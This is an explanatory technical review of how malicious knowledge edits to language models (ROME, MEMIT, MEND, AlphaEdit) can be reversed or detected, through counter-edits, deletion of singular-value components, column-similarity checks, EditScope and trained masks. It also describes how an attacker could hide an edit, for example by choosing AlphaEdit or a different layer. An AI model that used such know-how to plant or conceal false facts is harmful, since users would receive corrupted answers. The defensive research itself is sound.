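The toy example shows the overshoot. The army's key and the value for Athens are both (1, 0), Glasgow is (0, 1), and the malicious edit turned W₀ = [1 0; 0 1] into [0 0; 1 1]. Suppose the search finds v₂ = (1.5, 0), a stronger signal for Athens than the original. The counter-edit adds [1.5 0; −1 0] and produces [1.5 0; 0 1]. The army's output no longer contains any of Glasgow. But the key (0.6, 0.8), which originally returned (0.6, 0.8), closer to Glasgow, now returns (0.9, 0.8), closer to Athens. With v₂ = (1, 0), the same steps would have restored W₀ exactly.

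A real repairer will rarely have exactly the attacker's key, because it depends on the random texts that ROME averaged over. Write k₁ and u₁ for the attacker's vectors, k₂ and u₂ for the repairer's, and c for the number u₁ᵀk₂. Then

W₂ = W₀ + (v₂ − W₀k₂)u₂ᵀ + (v₁ − W₀k₁)(u₁ − cu₂)ᵀ

The last term is a remnant of the malicious update. Multiplying it by k₂ gives zero, so a repairer who checks the result with the same texts used for the counter-edit won't see it.

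In the toy case, suppose the repairer's key is (0.96, 0.28) instead of (1, 0). To isolate what remains of the malicious edit, suppose also that the repairer sets the correct value, (0.96, 0.28), without overshooting. The counter-edit then gives approximately [0.92 0.27; 0.08 0.73]. The repairer's key returns the correct value, but the attacker's key returns (0.92, 0.08), so 8 percent of the shift toward Glasgow remains. The largest error is in the key (0, 1), which the malicious edit had left alone and which now returns (0.27, 0.73) instead of (0, 1).

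MEMIT leaves part of the attacker's edit in place even when the keys match, because its least-squares fit only approximates the new value. If a single edit in one layer moves the output a fraction g of the way from its current value to the target, then after an edit and a counter-edit the output still contains g(1 − g) of the shift the attacker intended, or 9 percent when g = 0.9.

This cancellation doesn't happen if the repairer edits a different layer from the attacker. The malicious update stays in the weights in full, and the counter-edit has to outweigh it. Caddeo and colleagues didn't test this case, although it is likely when the repairer knows which fact was changed but not which method the attacker used.

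### Why "Arthur" got worse

Both models collapsed on the same four records when edited with ROME. The perplexities below are averages over the two models. For comparison, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, measured perplexities of about 69 for GPT2-XL and 49 for GPT-J before any editing, on a smaller set of similar sentences.

| Prompt | Original → false object | Perplexity after the edit | Perplexity after the counter-edit |
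|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago is a twin city of | Warsaw → Istanbul | 1,380,000 | 75,000 |
| Moscow is a twin city of | Amsterdam → Miami | 1,610,000 | 418,000 |
| Bay, which is located in | Philippines → Italy | 19,300 | 124,000 |
| Arthur is located in | Illinois → California | 27,600 | 17,800,000 |

The counter-edit for Arthur, a village in Illinois, raised perplexity more than 600-fold. Nearly all of that increase must come from GPT-J, because no counter-edited GPT2-XL exceeded 3,834 times its original perplexity.

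Caddeo and colleagues suggest that the type of relation is responsible. A city can have several twin cities, and many places share one state or country, so a change to one fact might spread to others. A simpler explanation is that all four prompts begin with a one-word subject. Yang and colleagues had already found this pattern in nearly all the CounterFact records that make ROME collapse GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and traced the collapses to a discrepancy in ROME's code.

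Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, found the same discrepancy independently. The published formula uses the averaged key throughout. The code mixes that average, k̄, with the key from the bare prompt, k°:

Δ = (v\* − Wk°) k̄ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

For most subjects the two keys are similar, and mixing them does little harm. But when a one-word subject opens the prompt, k° comes from the first token, which has no earlier tokens before it to influence it. In these two models, the internal vectors of first tokens differ greatly from those of later tokens, so the two keys barely overlap and the denominator falls close to zero. Yang and colleagues measured an average denominator of 0.04 in the collapse cases, compared with 9.6 in normal cases on GPT2-XL and 12.8 on GPT-J. The numerators differed by a factor of about two. Dividing the average numerators by the average denominators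 suggests that the collapsing updates are roughly 500 times too large.

Using k̄ everywhere confirmed the cause. The records that had driven GPT2-XL's perplexity as high as 26,085 now produced a perplexity of at most 71.

The discrepancy also explains why a counter-edit can't rescue these models. Replace uᵀ in the derivation with

wᵀ = k̄ᵀC⁻¹ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°)

Since wᵀk° = 1, the attacker's value cancels as before and leaves W₀ + (v₂ − W₀k°)wᵀ, which still contains the oversized wᵀ. Now how bad the damage is depends on v₂, which ROME had to search for inside a model that was already broken.

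If the counter-edit also draws new random texts, the damage can grow. In the toy model, let k° = (1, 0) and k̄ = (0.04, 1). Then wᵀ = (1, 25), and the malicious edit gives [0 −25; 1 26]. The unrelated key (0, 1) returns (−25, 26) instead of (0, 1). For the counter-edit, let the average be (0.01, 1), which is almost the same vector. Now wᵀ = (1, 100), and with v₂ = (1.5, 0) the result is [1.5 125; 0 −74]. The prompt about the army returns (1.5, 0), which clearly represents Athens. But the unrelated key returns (125, −74), about four times further from the correct value than before the repair. Something like this may have happened with Arthur, but this is a guess because Caddeo and colleagues didn't record the denominators.

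The risk of collapse is smaller than it looks, partly because an attacker has little use for a collapsed model. Gupta and colleagues show one repeating a single word. Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B avoid this kind of collapse because they put a special marker before the text, so the subject is never the first token. MEMIT caused no collapses either. Its formula for a single edit adds a positive constant to the denominator, which keeps the denominator away from zero. The risk is greatest when someone uses the original ROME code on GPT2-XL or GPT-J to reverse an edit made by another method, because the repair could destroy a working model.

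Gupta and colleagues published a corrected version, r-ROME. Over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J, it raised the paraphrase score from 96.3 to 99.1 percent and the neighborhood score from 75.8 to 80.6 percent, with almost no loss of efficacy. r-ROME doesn't fully solve the problem of one-word subjects. When Yang and colleagues tested their consistent version on the collapse cases, only 5 percent of the edits took effect on GPT2-XL and 31 percent on GPT-J, because the bare test prompt produces k° and the edit targeted k̄. All of the edits worked when random text preceded the prompt. A counter-edit made this way could therefore correct the answer when "Arthur" appears in the middle of a paragraph but fail when a question opens with "Arthur".

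### Scores that reward overshooting

According to the derivation, a successful counter-edit should make the model assign the original fact a higher probability than it did before the attack. Checking this requires scores for the unedited models. Caddeo and colleagues measured the unedited models, but their tables give efficacy, paraphrase and neighborhood scores only for the edited and counter-edited ones. Their significance tests also compare only those two states, so they can show that the counter-edit changed the model but not that it restored the model to its original state.

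The missing baselines are in the ROME paper. Meng and colleagues tested both models on larger samples of the same dataset. The samples look comparable, since the neighborhood scores after a ROME edit differ between the two studies by only 0.2 points on GPT2-XL and 0.1 on GPT-J.

By their figures, the unedited GPT2-XL preferred the original object on 77.8 percent of the edited prompts and 75.3 percent of the paraphrases. After ROME's counter-edit, those shares were 99.9 and 96.1 percent. On GPT-J, they rose from 83.7 and 81.4 percent to 99.9 and 97.9 percent. So in roughly a fifth of the records, the counter-edit gave the model a preference it had never had before, which may be useful to someone who wants a more accurate model but isn't a reversal of the malicious edit.

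Efficacy is also a weak test of whether the model answers correctly, because it compares the probabilities of only two objects. A model asked for Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue would pass if it gave French 3 percent, English 1 percent and Spanish 90 percent.

The neighborhood score can also miss damage from a counter-edit. In an ordinary editing experiment, the edit pushes the model toward the false object, while the correct answer for every neighbor is the original object, so spillover lowers the score. A counter-edit pushes the model toward the original object, so spillover helps the score instead. The neighbors in the Darrieux record, for example, are people such as Léon Blum and Montesquieu, all native French speakers. A model that had learned to answer "French" to every question about language would get a perfect score. In the toy example, if (0.6, 0.8) belonged to an organization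 in Athens that the original model had wrongly placed in Glasgow, the overshoot that flipped its answer would count as an improvement.

FT-L comes close to this extreme. Its neighborhood score fell to 10.2 percent after the edit and rose to 99.3 after the counter-edit, while the unedited GPT-J scores 83.0. Most likely, fine-tuning first taught the model to give the false object for almost any similar subject, then taught it to give the original object just as indiscriminately. Perplexity moved further from the original at each step, which supports this explanation. Fine-tuning has no step that cancels the earlier update the way ROME's formula does.

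Caddeo and colleagues made FT-L look worse than it had to by switching off the limit on how far each weight could move. On GPT-J, Meng and colleagues got a neighborhood score of 78.6 with the limit and 10.3 without it, and the later study's score was almost the same as the 10.3.

They also combine the three scores into a harmonic mean. FT-L's counter-edit gets 99.6, the highest in the study, compared with 93.3 for ROME and 93.2 for MEMIT on the same model. Based on the baselines from Meng and colleagues, an exact copy of the unedited GPT-J, which would be a perfect reversal, would score about 83 and rank last.

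A better target for a counter-edit than a single answer would be the original model's whole distribution over next words. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* includes a baseline that uses an estimate of that distribution as its target.

### The other correct answers

Li, Zhang and colleagues had raised the problem three years earlier in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2023), and they did compare the result with the original model. They looked at questions with several correct answers. Uri Avnery, for example, received the Sokolov Award, the Right Livelihood Award and at least three others. In an experiment called Round-Edit, they changed one award to a false one, "Hero of the Mongolian People's Republic", and then changed it back to see what happened to the other awards, which were not part of either edit.

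The ROUNDEDIT dataset has 5,000 such cases built from Wikidata. Half are hard cases, where the correct answers don't resemble one another in meaning, and half are easy cases, where they do, so strengthening one answer tends to strengthen the rest.

The main measure is distortion, which compares the probabilities of all the correct objects in the original model and the twice-edited one. Li and colleagues rescale each model's probabilities to add up to 1, then calculate the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average KL divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint. If two correct objects start at 50 percent each and end at 90 and 10, the divergence is about 0.10 with natural logarithms. The divergence can't exceed 1, so the published scores appear to be multiplied by 100.

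The ignore rate is the share of the other correct objects that became less probable than in the original model. The failure rate is the share of cases in which more than half of them did. These are the results for the hard cases on GPT-J:

| Method | Edit success (%) | Distortion | Ignore rate (%) | Failure rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 16.1 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| MEND | 99.1 | 14.4 | 87.6 | 86.6 |
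| ROME | 99.8 | 14.0 | 79.0 | 77.6 |
| MEMIT | 99.7 | 13.5 | 72.0 | 70.4 |
| MEMIT with Multi-Label Edit | 80.3 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 |

The Sokolov Award was again more probable than the false award, but most of the other awards had become less probable. The easy cases showed about half as much distortion, and ROME's ignore rate was still 67 percent.

Li and colleagues describe this as potentially irreversible damage to the model's knowledge. The derivation suggests a milder interpretation, at least for ROME. If the keys match, the second edit cancels the malicious one, and the distortion comes from strengthening one correct answer too much. Applying only the second edit to an untouched model would then distort it about as much. Neither Li and colleagues nor Caddeo and colleagues report this control.

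*Editing the Mind of Giants*, a later survey by Hsueh, Huang and colleagues (2024), offers some indirect support. It reports the same test with in-context editing, which leaves the weights alone, and finds a distortion of 13.4 and an ignore rate of 73.5 percent, close to the results for MEMIT. Naming one answer in the prompt seems to make the model ignore the others about as much as writing it into the weights does.

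The survey also shows a weakness of the ignore rate, which counts any drop in probability, however small. SERAC, an editor that stores edits in an external memory and checks whether one applies to each question, had a distortion of only 3.8 but an ignore rate of 99.6 percent. Its edits succeeded only half the time, and Hsueh and colleagues think it failed to apply most of them.

As a remedy, Li and colleagues propose Multi-Label Edit, which uses MEMIT's ability to make several edits at once to write back three correct objects together. On the hard cases, it cut distortion from 13.5 to 2.7 on GPT-J and from 10.3 to 2.7 on GPT2-XL. It also lowered edit success by almost 20 points on GPT-J, but by under 2 on GPT2-XL. Part of the drop in distortion is built in, because some of the scored objects are ones the method has just written.

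These measures can also miss overshooting. With an ignore rate of 3.8 percent, about 96 percent of the other correct objects ended up at least as probable as before, and most of them probably rose above their original level. Distortion doesn't reflect this if the whole set rises together, because it depends only on relative shares within the set. For the same reason, it doesn't reflect a lingering preference for the Mongolian title, which isn't in the set.

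Multi-Label Edit also requires the repairer to know the other correct answers. Li and colleagues took these answers from Wikidata, which lists the awards Avnery received, whether or not the original model associated them with him.

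## Removing an unknown edit by deleting the strongest components of the weights

A counter-edit only works if the repairer knows which fact to put back. In *Tracing and Reversing Rank-One Model Edits*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) proposed a method for a repairer who has only the altered model. The repairer splits the edited weight matrix into simple components and deletes the largest. This takes no training, unlike the mask in *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026), which researchers train on sample edits. An expanded version, *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (ICLR 2026), also tests the method on edits by MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit.

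The method relies on the strength of the edit. To make a model answer "Glasgow" when asked where the Hellenic Army is headquartered, a ROME update has to outweigh everything else the model has learned about the headquarters. Youssef and colleagues therefore expected the update to appear among the largest components of the edited matrix, and the original answer to remain in the smaller ones.

### The method on a small matrix

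Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix W as a sum of rank-one components:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each uᵢ and vᵢ is a vector of length 1. The u vectors are perpendicular to one another, and so are the v vectors. The singular value σᵢ is the size of the component, and the sum runs from the largest component to the smallest. Each component responds to the part of the input along vᵢ and produces an output along uᵢ. Removing the k largest components gives a bottom-rank approximation. Below, x is a subject's key.

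As before, the first entry of an output stands for Athens and the second for Glasgow. Suppose the original matrix W₀ = [0 2; 1 0] has a component of size 2 that produces Athens, [0 2; 0 0], and one of size 1 that produces Glasgow, [0 0; 1 0]. The Hellenic Army's key is x = (0.5, 1). An attacker adds the rank-one update Δ = [0 0; 9 0], so the edited matrix is [0 2; 10 0].

The edited matrix has a component of size 10, [0 0; 10 0], and one of size 2, [0 2; 0 0]. Deleting the larger one leaves [0 2; 0 0].

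| Key | Original output | Edited output | Output after deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1), the Hellenic Army | (2, 0.5) | (2, 5) | (2, 0) |
| (1, 0), a subject that really is in Glasgow | (0, 1) | (0, 10) | (0, 0) |

The layer again returns Athens for the army, and the repairer didn't need to know that the edit concerned the army. But the deleted component had a size of 10, of which 9 came from the edit and 1 from the original matrix. The layer needed that 1 to return Glasgow for the subject that really is there, and it now returns nothing for that subject.

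The order of the components also matters. Suppose the matrix had a third input and a third output, linked by a component of size 20 that served an unrelated purpose. Deleting only the largest component would remove this one and leave the edit in place. To remove the edit, the repairer would have to set k = 2, which deletes both components.

For any matrix, the deletion amounts to

W̃ = (I − u₁u₁ᵀ − … − u_ku_kᵀ)W

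where I is the identity matrix. The repaired layer computes its output as before and then drops whatever lies along the k deleted output directions, for every subject. If u₁ points exactly in the direction in which the update moves the output, then deleting one component removes the update completely and leaves (I − u₁u₁ᵀ)W₀. So even in the best case, the repairer gets back the original matrix without its own outputs in that direction.

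### How much of an edit the largest components contain

Youssef and colleagues checked how well this picture fits real models, using ROME edits from ten CounterFact relations. They compared the direction of each update with the directions of the edited matrix's components. Their measure was cosine similarity, which here is 1 for vectors on the same line and 0 for perpendicular ones. These are the average similarities for the five largest components:

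| Component | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2nd | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 3rd | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4th | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 5th | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

The largest component of the weights is almost the same as the edit on GPT2-XL, but on Llama 3 the edit is spread over many components and the largest one barely resembles it.

The sum of the squared similarities is the share of the update's squared length that lies along the deleted directions. Based on the published averages and standard deviations, the largest component accounts for about 97 percent on GPT2-XL. On GPT-J, the two largest together account for about 89 percent. On Llama 3, the largest accounts for only about 10 percent, the four largest for 62 percent and the 15 largest for 78 percent. Removing an edit will therefore probably require deleting one component on GPT2-XL,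 two on GPT-J and many more on Llama 3.

### Results for ROME

For the main test, Youssef and colleagues made 310 separate ROME edits, 10 for each of 31 CounterFact relations, and deleted up to 15 components from each edited matrix. Each table cell gives reversal accuracy followed by editing accuracy, in percent. The Qwen2.5 figures are for r-ROME, the corrected version of the ROME code. ROME and r-ROME gave nearly the same results on the other three models.

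| k | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 / 100 | 0.3 / 100 | 1.0 / 100 | 0.7 / 100 |
| 1 | 87.1 / 7.4 | 32.3 / 60.7 | 5.5 / 95.5 | 30.3 / 64.5 |
| 2 | 88.4 / 4.8 | 72.9 / 6.8 | 28.4 / 66.5 | 49.7 / 43.2 |
| 5 | 91.3 / 1.9 | 77.4 / 3.2 | 66.8 / 20.3 | 55.8 / 35.2 |
| 10 | 93.9 / 1.9 | 78.1 / 2.6 | 76.8 / 9.0 | 62.3 / 27.4 |
| 15 | 93.9 / 1.0 | 78.7 / 2.3 | 80.0 / 6.5 | 62.9 / 24.2 |
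| Best reversal | 94.5 (k = 11) | 80.0 (k = 14) | 80.0 (k = 15) | 62.9 (k = 15) |

Reversal accuracy closely tracks the similarities as components are deleted. GPT2-XL recovers after one deletion, GPT-J after two, and Llama 3 only gradually. On Llama 3 and Qwen2.5, accuracy was still rising slowly at k = 15, the largest value in this test, so a higher k might have improved it slightly. Fifteen components are less than 1 percent of the total in any of these matrices.

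The probabilities recovered too. For r-ROME edits, these are the average KL divergences from the original model on the edited prompts:

| Model | Before deletion | After deletion (k = 15) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 5.81 | 0.01 |
| GPT-J | 11.41 | 0.24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.00 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.79 | 1.54 |

On GPT2-XL, the repaired model's next-word probabilities are almost identical to the original's. On Qwen2.5, the KL divergence between the repaired and original models has a standard deviation of 3.11, twice its average. Since KL divergence can't be negative, a spread that wide means many prompts recovered well while some remained far off, which fits the 24 percent of prompts that still produced the edited answer.

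Youssef and colleagues repeated the ROME test on more varied relations from YAGO, a public knowledge base. The best reversal accuracies were 97 percent on GPT2-XL, 84 on GPT-J and 73 on Llama 3.

### Why the original answer is harder to recover

On every model, deletion removed the edited answer more often than it restored the original one. At k = 15, GPT-J still gave the edited answer on 2 percent of the prompts, the original on 79 percent, and something else on the remaining 19 percent or so.

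Part of the gap exists because restoring the original answer is a stricter test than removing the edited one. Removal only requires some other token to become more probable than the edited answer, while restoration requires one particular token to become the most probable out of tens of thousands.

The deletion also removes some of the support for the original answer. Suppose an edit changes a layer's output for the army from (2, 0.5) to (0, 2.5), a shift of (−2, 2) that weakens Athens and strengthens Glasgow. If the largest component lies exactly along that line, deleting it removes everything the layer outputs in that direction and leaves (1.25, 1.25). The layer no longer favors Glasgow, but it doesn't return to favoring Athens either, so the model's answer now depends on its other layers.

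The sample outputs include several cases of this kind. GPT2-XL originally placed National Highway 45 in Georgia, the edit changed the answer to Venezuela, and after the deletion the model answered Mexico. Llama 3 originally gave the singer Doug Paisley's citizenship as Canadian, the edit changed it to Belgian, and after the deletion the model answered "the United States".

In other cases, deleting components did not remove the edit. Llama 3 originally completed "Immaculate Machine, that was started in" with "2003". The edit changed this to "Sheffield", and the model still answered "Sheffield" after 15 components were deleted.

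Comparing single tokens can make a repair look worse than it is. GPT2-XL originally called David Beckham a professional "soccer player", and the repaired model called him a "footballer". This counts as a failure, although the two words mean the same thing. However, the edited object was "football", so the new word may be a trace of the edit.

Some reversals count as correct without restoring a fact. When prompted for the director of *The Mirror*, the unedited GPT-J continued with "a man who has been", and the repaired model gave the same words. Common words such as "a" or "the" are probably easier to recover than the name of a particular city, so reversal accuracy may overstate how many facts are restored.

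### MEMIT, MEND and AlphaEdit

These three methods change several matrices at once, and Youssef and colleagues deleted the same number of components from each matrix. Each cell in the table below gives the best reversal accuracy, followed by the k that achieved it and the share of the matrix's components that k represents. The last two columns cover 1,000 edits, made either all at once or in ten successive batches of 100. They excluded failed edits. A dash means they reported no result.

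| Method and model | One edit | 1,000 at once | 1,000 in batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 74% (k = 1, under 1%) | – | – |
| MEND, GPT-J | 71% (k = 1, under 1%) | – | – |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | – | – | 81% (k = 750, 47%) |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | – | 59% (k = 105, 3%) | 59% (k = 125, 3%) |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 75% (k = 54, 1%) | 67% (k = 490, 12%) | – |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 55% (k = 33, 1%) | 47% (k = 1,065, 30%) | 49% (k = 565, 16%) |
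| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 81% (k = 475, 30%) | 81% (k = 550, 34%) | 81% (k = 465, 29%) |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 64% (k = 2,162, 53%) | 63% (k = 1,065, 26%) | 62% (k = 1,165, 28%) |

The largest component contains almost all of a MEND edit. Deleting it reduced editing accuracy to zero on GPT2-XL and to 0.8 percent on GPT-J. Deleting the second-largest component as well cut reversal accuracy on GPT-J from 71 to 11 percent. On GPT2-XL, reversal accuracy had fallen to 20 percent by the time three components were deleted (k = 3), and the edited answer had returned on 12 percent of the prompts. Reversal accuracy then partly recovered as k increased but never returned to its k = 1 level. The models evidently needed their second-largest components to give the original answers.

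MEMIT edits are harder to find among the components than ROME edits, because MEMIT divides each change among several layers, so the part in any one layer is smaller and ranks lower. On Mistral 7B, deleting the five largest components from every edited matrix left the false answer in place on 94 percent of the prompts, and deleting ten left it on 72 percent. On Qwen2.5, the false answer remained on 6 percent of the prompts, but the original answer came back on only 55 percent.

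AlphaEdit requires by far the most deletion. Each edited matrix in Llama 3 has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns in the form that Youssef and colleagues use, so it has at most 4,096 components. The best result for a single edit came from deleting the 2,162 largest components (k = 2,162) from each of five matrices. That is 53 percent of the components and, because they are the largest, more than 53 percent of each matrix's total squared size.

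Youssef and colleagues attribute this to the projection that AlphaEdit uses to protect existing facts. They think the projection makes the edit less pronounced, so the edit is no longer among the largest components. This resembles the toy example with the unrelated component of size 20, except that here about 2,000 components have to be deleted before the edit is gone.

Surprisingly, the model still gave the original next token on 64 percent of the prompts after its strongest components were deleted. Youssef and colleagues suggest that the smaller components still encode the original object, but the other layers may also be able to produce the answer without much help from the edited ones. In the causal tracing experiment on GPT2-XL, restoring a single internal vector recovered less than half of the probability that the noise had removed, so no single layer seemed to store the whole fact.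 Deleting the edited matrices entirely would help to distinguish the two explanations. If reversal accuracy stayed about the same, the smaller components would account for little of it.

With 1,000 edits, accuracy hardly changed for AlphaEdit but fell by about 8 points for MEMIT on both Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5. Llama 3 needed only about half as many deletions for 1,000 AlphaEdit edits as for one, most likely because accuracy barely changes over a wide range of k, so the exact position of the maximum means little.

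### Choosing how much to delete

Youssef and colleagues' best results used information that a real repairer would lack, although they write that their method needs no information about the edit. The deletion itself needs none, but to find the best k, they compared the repaired model's answers with the original model's answers to the edited prompts. They also applied the deletion to the matrices they had edited.

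For ROME, the choice of k is not a serious problem. A repairer who always deleted 15 components would have come within about 1.5 points of the best result on all four models. The same rule works badly for other methods:

| Method and model | Reversal accuracy at k = 15 | Best reversal accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 65% | 74% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 55% | 71% |
| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 43% | 75% |
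| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 55% |

A repairer who doesn't know which method the attacker used therefore can't rely on a small fixed k. They also can't adjust k by checking when the false answer disappears, because they don't know the false answer or the prompt that produces it.

A much larger fixed k works better than one would expect from these figures. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* uses this kind of deletion as a baseline for a method designed to keep the other edits. The baseline deletes 256 components per edited matrix on GPT2-XL and 512 on larger models, regardless of the editing method. The paper tests it by making 1,000 edits with CounterFact facts and comparing the model's next token with the original model's on the prompts for 50 of those edits in each of two runs.

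| Method and model | Match with original before deletion | Match with original after deletion | Other edits still in effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 4% | 86% | 5% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 0% | 84% | 1% |
| MEMIT, Llama 3 8B | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 1% | 55% | 2% |

On GPT2-XL, these results are slightly better than the best ones from Youssef and colleagues, though the samples and settings differ. On Llama 3, the result for AlphaEdit is about 8 points worse. So a repairer can get fairly close to their best results without tuning k on the original model's answers.

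GPT-J edited with MEMIT was an exception. After 100 edits, the model's next token on reworded prompts matched the original model's in 35 percent of cases, and deleting 512 components per matrix raised this only to 40 percent. With ROME edits on GPT-J, the same deletion raised the match rate from 31 to 81 percent. Youssef and colleagues got their best result for MEMIT on GPT-J with about 105 components, so 512 in each of several layers may be too many.

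The main drawback, shown in the last column of the table, is that the deletion removed almost all of the other 950 edits along with the 50 that the researchers checked. The method is therefore suitable for a model whose edits are all malicious, whether it has one or many, but a poor choice for a model with many useful edits.

### Finding the altered matrices

Deleting components everywhere would remove genuine knowledge from many untouched layers, so a repairer needs to know which matrix the attacker changed. Youssef and colleagues tried two ways to find it.

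The simpler check uses only the weights. Each column of W is the vector that the layer adds to its output when one entry of the key is active. ROME adds a multiple of the same vector, v\* − Wk in the earlier notation, to every column. In GPT2-XL and GPT-J, more than 80 percent of the multipliers have the same sign, so the edit moves most columns in the same direction. To detect this, Youssef and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity of every pair of columns.

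In the unedited GPT2-XL matrix, the average was 0.00009. An edit raised it to between 0.0055 and 0.018, depending on the relation, an increase of at least 60 times. On GPT-J, it rose from 0.0002 to at least 0.0016. None of the unedited layers in these two models had values nearly as high, so an auditor can find the edited layer by comparing layers within a single model, without a clean copy.

The check fails on Llama 3 because about half of the multiples are positive and half negative, so the tilts cancel out and the average stays close to zero.

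The other check measures how much the model's output changes as the repairer deletes components. Youssef and colleagues had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens each, for every k from 0 to 15, and counted the different continuations of each passage. GPT-J produced an average of 1.37 different continuations per passage with unedited weights and 2.46 with edited weights. For Llama 3, the averages were 1.36 and 1.84.

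This check gives a signal on Llama 3, unlike the column comparison. But the difference is small, and an auditor who has never seen the clean model needs another way to know what value is normal for that layer.

On unedited weights, deleting up to 15 components left most continuations of ordinary text unchanged, so deleting that many probably does little harm to the model's general abilities. The experiment didn't test deleting the hundreds or thousands of components needed to reverse AlphaEdit's edits, where harm is much more likely.

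### Reading the new answer from the weights

Deletion can remove an edit without revealing what it was. Youssef and colleagues built EditScope to recover the edited object from the altered weights without using the attacker's prompt.

EditScope trains a language model to predict the object of an unknown edit from the edited weight matrix. The investigator first makes several hundred edits with known objects and saves the edited matrix from each. For each saved matrix, the investigator inserts it into the model, gives the model a fixed input of five invented tokens, and trains one layer so that the model outputs the object of that edit. Because the input is always the same, only the inserted matrix can make the output differ between edits. After training, the investigator inserts the suspicious matrix and reads the output.

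Youssef and colleagues trained EditScope on 600 ROME edits from 20 relations and tested it on 300 others. It produced the right object in about 99 percent of cases on GPT2-XL and GPT-J and more than 97 percent on Llama 3. On 11 relations absent from training, accuracy was about 2 points lower on GPT-J and 3 points lower on Llama 3. The method worked when they trained either the edited layer, with the edited matrix frozen, or an earlier layer. Accuracy fell as they moved to later layers.

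They attribute the high accuracy to overfitting by ROME, in which an edited matrix makes "Glasgow" more likely even when the prompt isn't about the Hellenic Army. The results for other editing methods fit this explanation.

| Method and model | Accuracy, familiar relations | Accuracy, new relations |
|---|---|---|
| MEND, GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 99.2% |
| MEND, GPT-J | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 83.4% |
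| MEMIT, Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 61.2% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 0.1% |

EditScope fails almost completely on AlphaEdit. Youssef and colleagues think this is because AlphaEdit avoids overfitting to the new object, which makes the object less prominent in the weights. An attacker could hide a false answer from this kind of analysis just by using AlphaEdit instead of ROME, and both are available in the same public software.

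EditScope also requires more than the altered model. In these experiments, the training edits used the same editing method and layers as the test edits, so an investigator would have to identify or guess both. More importantly, each training matrix was a copy of the clean matrix with one edit added. An investigator without the clean matrix would have to make the training edits on top of the unknown one, which is a different and probably harder task. An investigator with the clean matrix could simply subtract it from the edited one, then also use the method of Sun and colleagues to look for the subject.

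Knowing the object still leaves many possible facts, so Youssef and colleagues trained a simple classifier to narrow the search. It identifies the relation, such as the location of a headquarters or a person's native language, from the edited matrix. They compressed each matrix to 50 numbers and used 50 training edits per relation. With two possible relations, the classifier was right in 99 percent of cases on GPT2-XL, 96 percent on GPT-J and 92 percent on Llama 3. With 30 relations, it was right in 65, 57 and 27 percent of cases respectively, compared with about 4 percent for guessing. The classifier is therefore most useful to an investigator who already suspects a few kinds of fact.

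## One mask that reverses many edits

Deleting the largest components of an edited matrix often restores the original answer, even though the model is never given that answer. This suggests that an edit may suppress the original fact without erasing it. In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Holmov, Youssef and colleagues tested this idea by looking for one set of weights that would reverse thousands of different edits when set to zero. Their example is an edit that changes the element Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton.

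ROME's edited matrix, Ŵ, returns v\* for Curie's key, so the value that the original W returned for that key is gone from this matrix. But the update has rank one, with row vector uᵀ, so Ŵx = Wx for every key x with uᵀx = 0. A key in GPT2-XL has 6,400 entries, so the edit leaves the matrix's output unchanged on a 6,399-dimensional space of keys, and it doesn't change the other 47 layers. Whether the unchanged parts contain enough information to produce "radium" remains open.

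### Training the mask

The mask K is a matrix of zeros and ones with the same shape as the edited matrix Ŵ. Multiplying the two entry by entry, written Ŵ ⊙ K, keeps each weight where K has a 1 and sets it to zero where K has a 0. Setting a weight to zero removes both the edit's change and the weight's original value.

In the earlier toy example, the mask [1 1; 0 1] changes the edited matrix from [0 0; 1 1] to [0 0; 0 1]. The Hellenic Army's key, (1, 0), now returns (0, 0) instead of the value for Glasgow. The layer no longer supports the false answer, but it doesn't supply Athens either, so the correct answer has to come from elsewhere in the model.

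For ROME, Holmov and colleagues made 3,000 separate edits from ten CounterFact relations and saved the edited matrix from each. During training, they inserted each fact's matrix, applied the shared mask and adjusted only the mask. Because a choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient, they trained values between the two and rounded them at the end. For MEMIT, they made 1,000 edits in one batch and trained a mask for only the last edited layer.

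Training minimizes a loss with three parts:

L = 3.26 L_KL + max(0, L_sparsity − 0.10) + max(0, L_restoration + 3)

The restoration loss is log P(o′) − log P(o), where P(o′) and P(o) are the masked model's probabilities for the edited and original objects. The penalty is zero once the original object is about 20 times as probable as the edited one. If the masked model assigns 40 percent to radium, the original object, and 10 percent to krypton, the edited one, the penalty is about 1.6. If krypton falls to 1 percent, the penalty is zero.

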